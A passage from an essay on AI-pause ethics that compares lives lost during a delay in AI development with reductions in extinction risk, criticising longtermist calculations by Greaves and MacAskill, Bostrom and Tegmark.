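The third row describes someone who quotes the lives lost per second of delay but counts extinction as the death of only eight billion people. By that count, delaying one second to prevent certain extinction would be wrong. Barnett avoids this mistake because he mostly compares present lives with other present lives.

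The last row shows the opposite mistake. Someone who counts every future generation that extinction would prevent, but not the people who would die during a pause, would have to support a thousand-year pause for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

Some longtermist writing encourages these readings. In a 2019 passage that Globaia quotes, Greaves and MacAskill say that when evaluating actions, we may simply ignore the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Every death during a realistic pause in AI development would fall within that period.

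Ignoring the lives lost to a pause makes no difference to a total utilitarian if the pause greatly reduces risk. One percentage point of 10¹⁶ lives is 10¹⁴, about 140,000 times the number that a ten-year pause could lose. But longtermists also appeal to very small reductions in risk, and ignoring the losses can then change the answer. Bostrom valued a cut of a millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives. At the upper estimate of 72 million lives lost per year of delay, a one-year pause that achieved only that cut would be justified. A two-year pause would not be, because it would lose 144 million.

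Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a similarly one-sided answer to a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance. Globaia quotes his reply that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true if extinction happens, but otherwise those issues still matter, as do the patients who died waiting for a cure.

Campaigners can argue for a short pause without appealing to the far future. Even if only people alive today count, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Campaigners who argue this way would have to be open about the people who would die during the wait, because those deaths are then the main argument against a pause.
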